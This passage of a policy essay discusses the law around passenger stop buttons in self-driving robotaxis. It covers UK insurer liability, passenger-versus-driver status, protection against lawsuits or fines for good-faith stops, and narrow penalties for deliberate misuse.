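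A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate victims when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If a similar crash happened in Britain with an approved car driving itself, Avila's family would not have to prove a software defect before receiving compensation.

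A stop request fits the categories of driver and passenger fairly well. A passenger who asks the car to pull over hasn't taken over the driving, so she should still count as a passenger. If she grabs the steering wheel, it would be reasonable to treat her as the driver from that moment.

### What a stop button needs in law

These cases and rules support two legal protections for passengers, although other conclusions are possible. The first is that a passenger should have no duty to press the button. The second is that she should face no penalty for pressing it in good faith, meaning that she wanted to leave the car or honestly believed, even if mistakenly, that there was a danger.

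Both protections also make sense for safety. If passengers feared a lawsuit for failing to press stop, they would press it at every jolt, causing needless stops. If they feared a fine for a false alarm, some would hesitate when the car was heading for a closed lane.

The first protection has to cover civil claims as well as crimes, or companies could bring the duty back indirectly. Suppose a robotaxi crash costs a passenger $300,000 and a jury finds her 20 percent at fault for not pressing stop. She would receive $240,000, and in many states she would receive nothing if her share of the fault were above half. Lawmakers could prevent this by barring companies from using a passenger's failure to press stop as a defense. They should also bar companies from writing a duty to monitor the car into their terms of service.

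If a passenger stops the car in good faith and the stop injures someone, the company should pay, because it designed the control and its software usually determined where the car stopped. The injured person would still get compensation, and all riders would share the cost.

The case for penalizing misuse is that some passengers stop the car in bad faith. A teenager who presses an emergency stop on a freeway for a video could kill the driver behind. Railways commonly fine passengers who pull the emergency alarm without good reason, and similar fines may be justified for robotaxi passengers. Companies could also find it hard to offer a strong emergency control if abusing it had no consequences.

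The law could make it an offense for a passenger to order an immediate emergency stop, but only if prosecutors prove that the passenger knew there was no emergency. If a passenger repeatedly asks the car to pull over needlessly, the company could charge a fee or close the account. Even a narrow offense might make some frightened passengers hesitate, so the label on the button should say that passengers won't get into trouble for an honest mistake.
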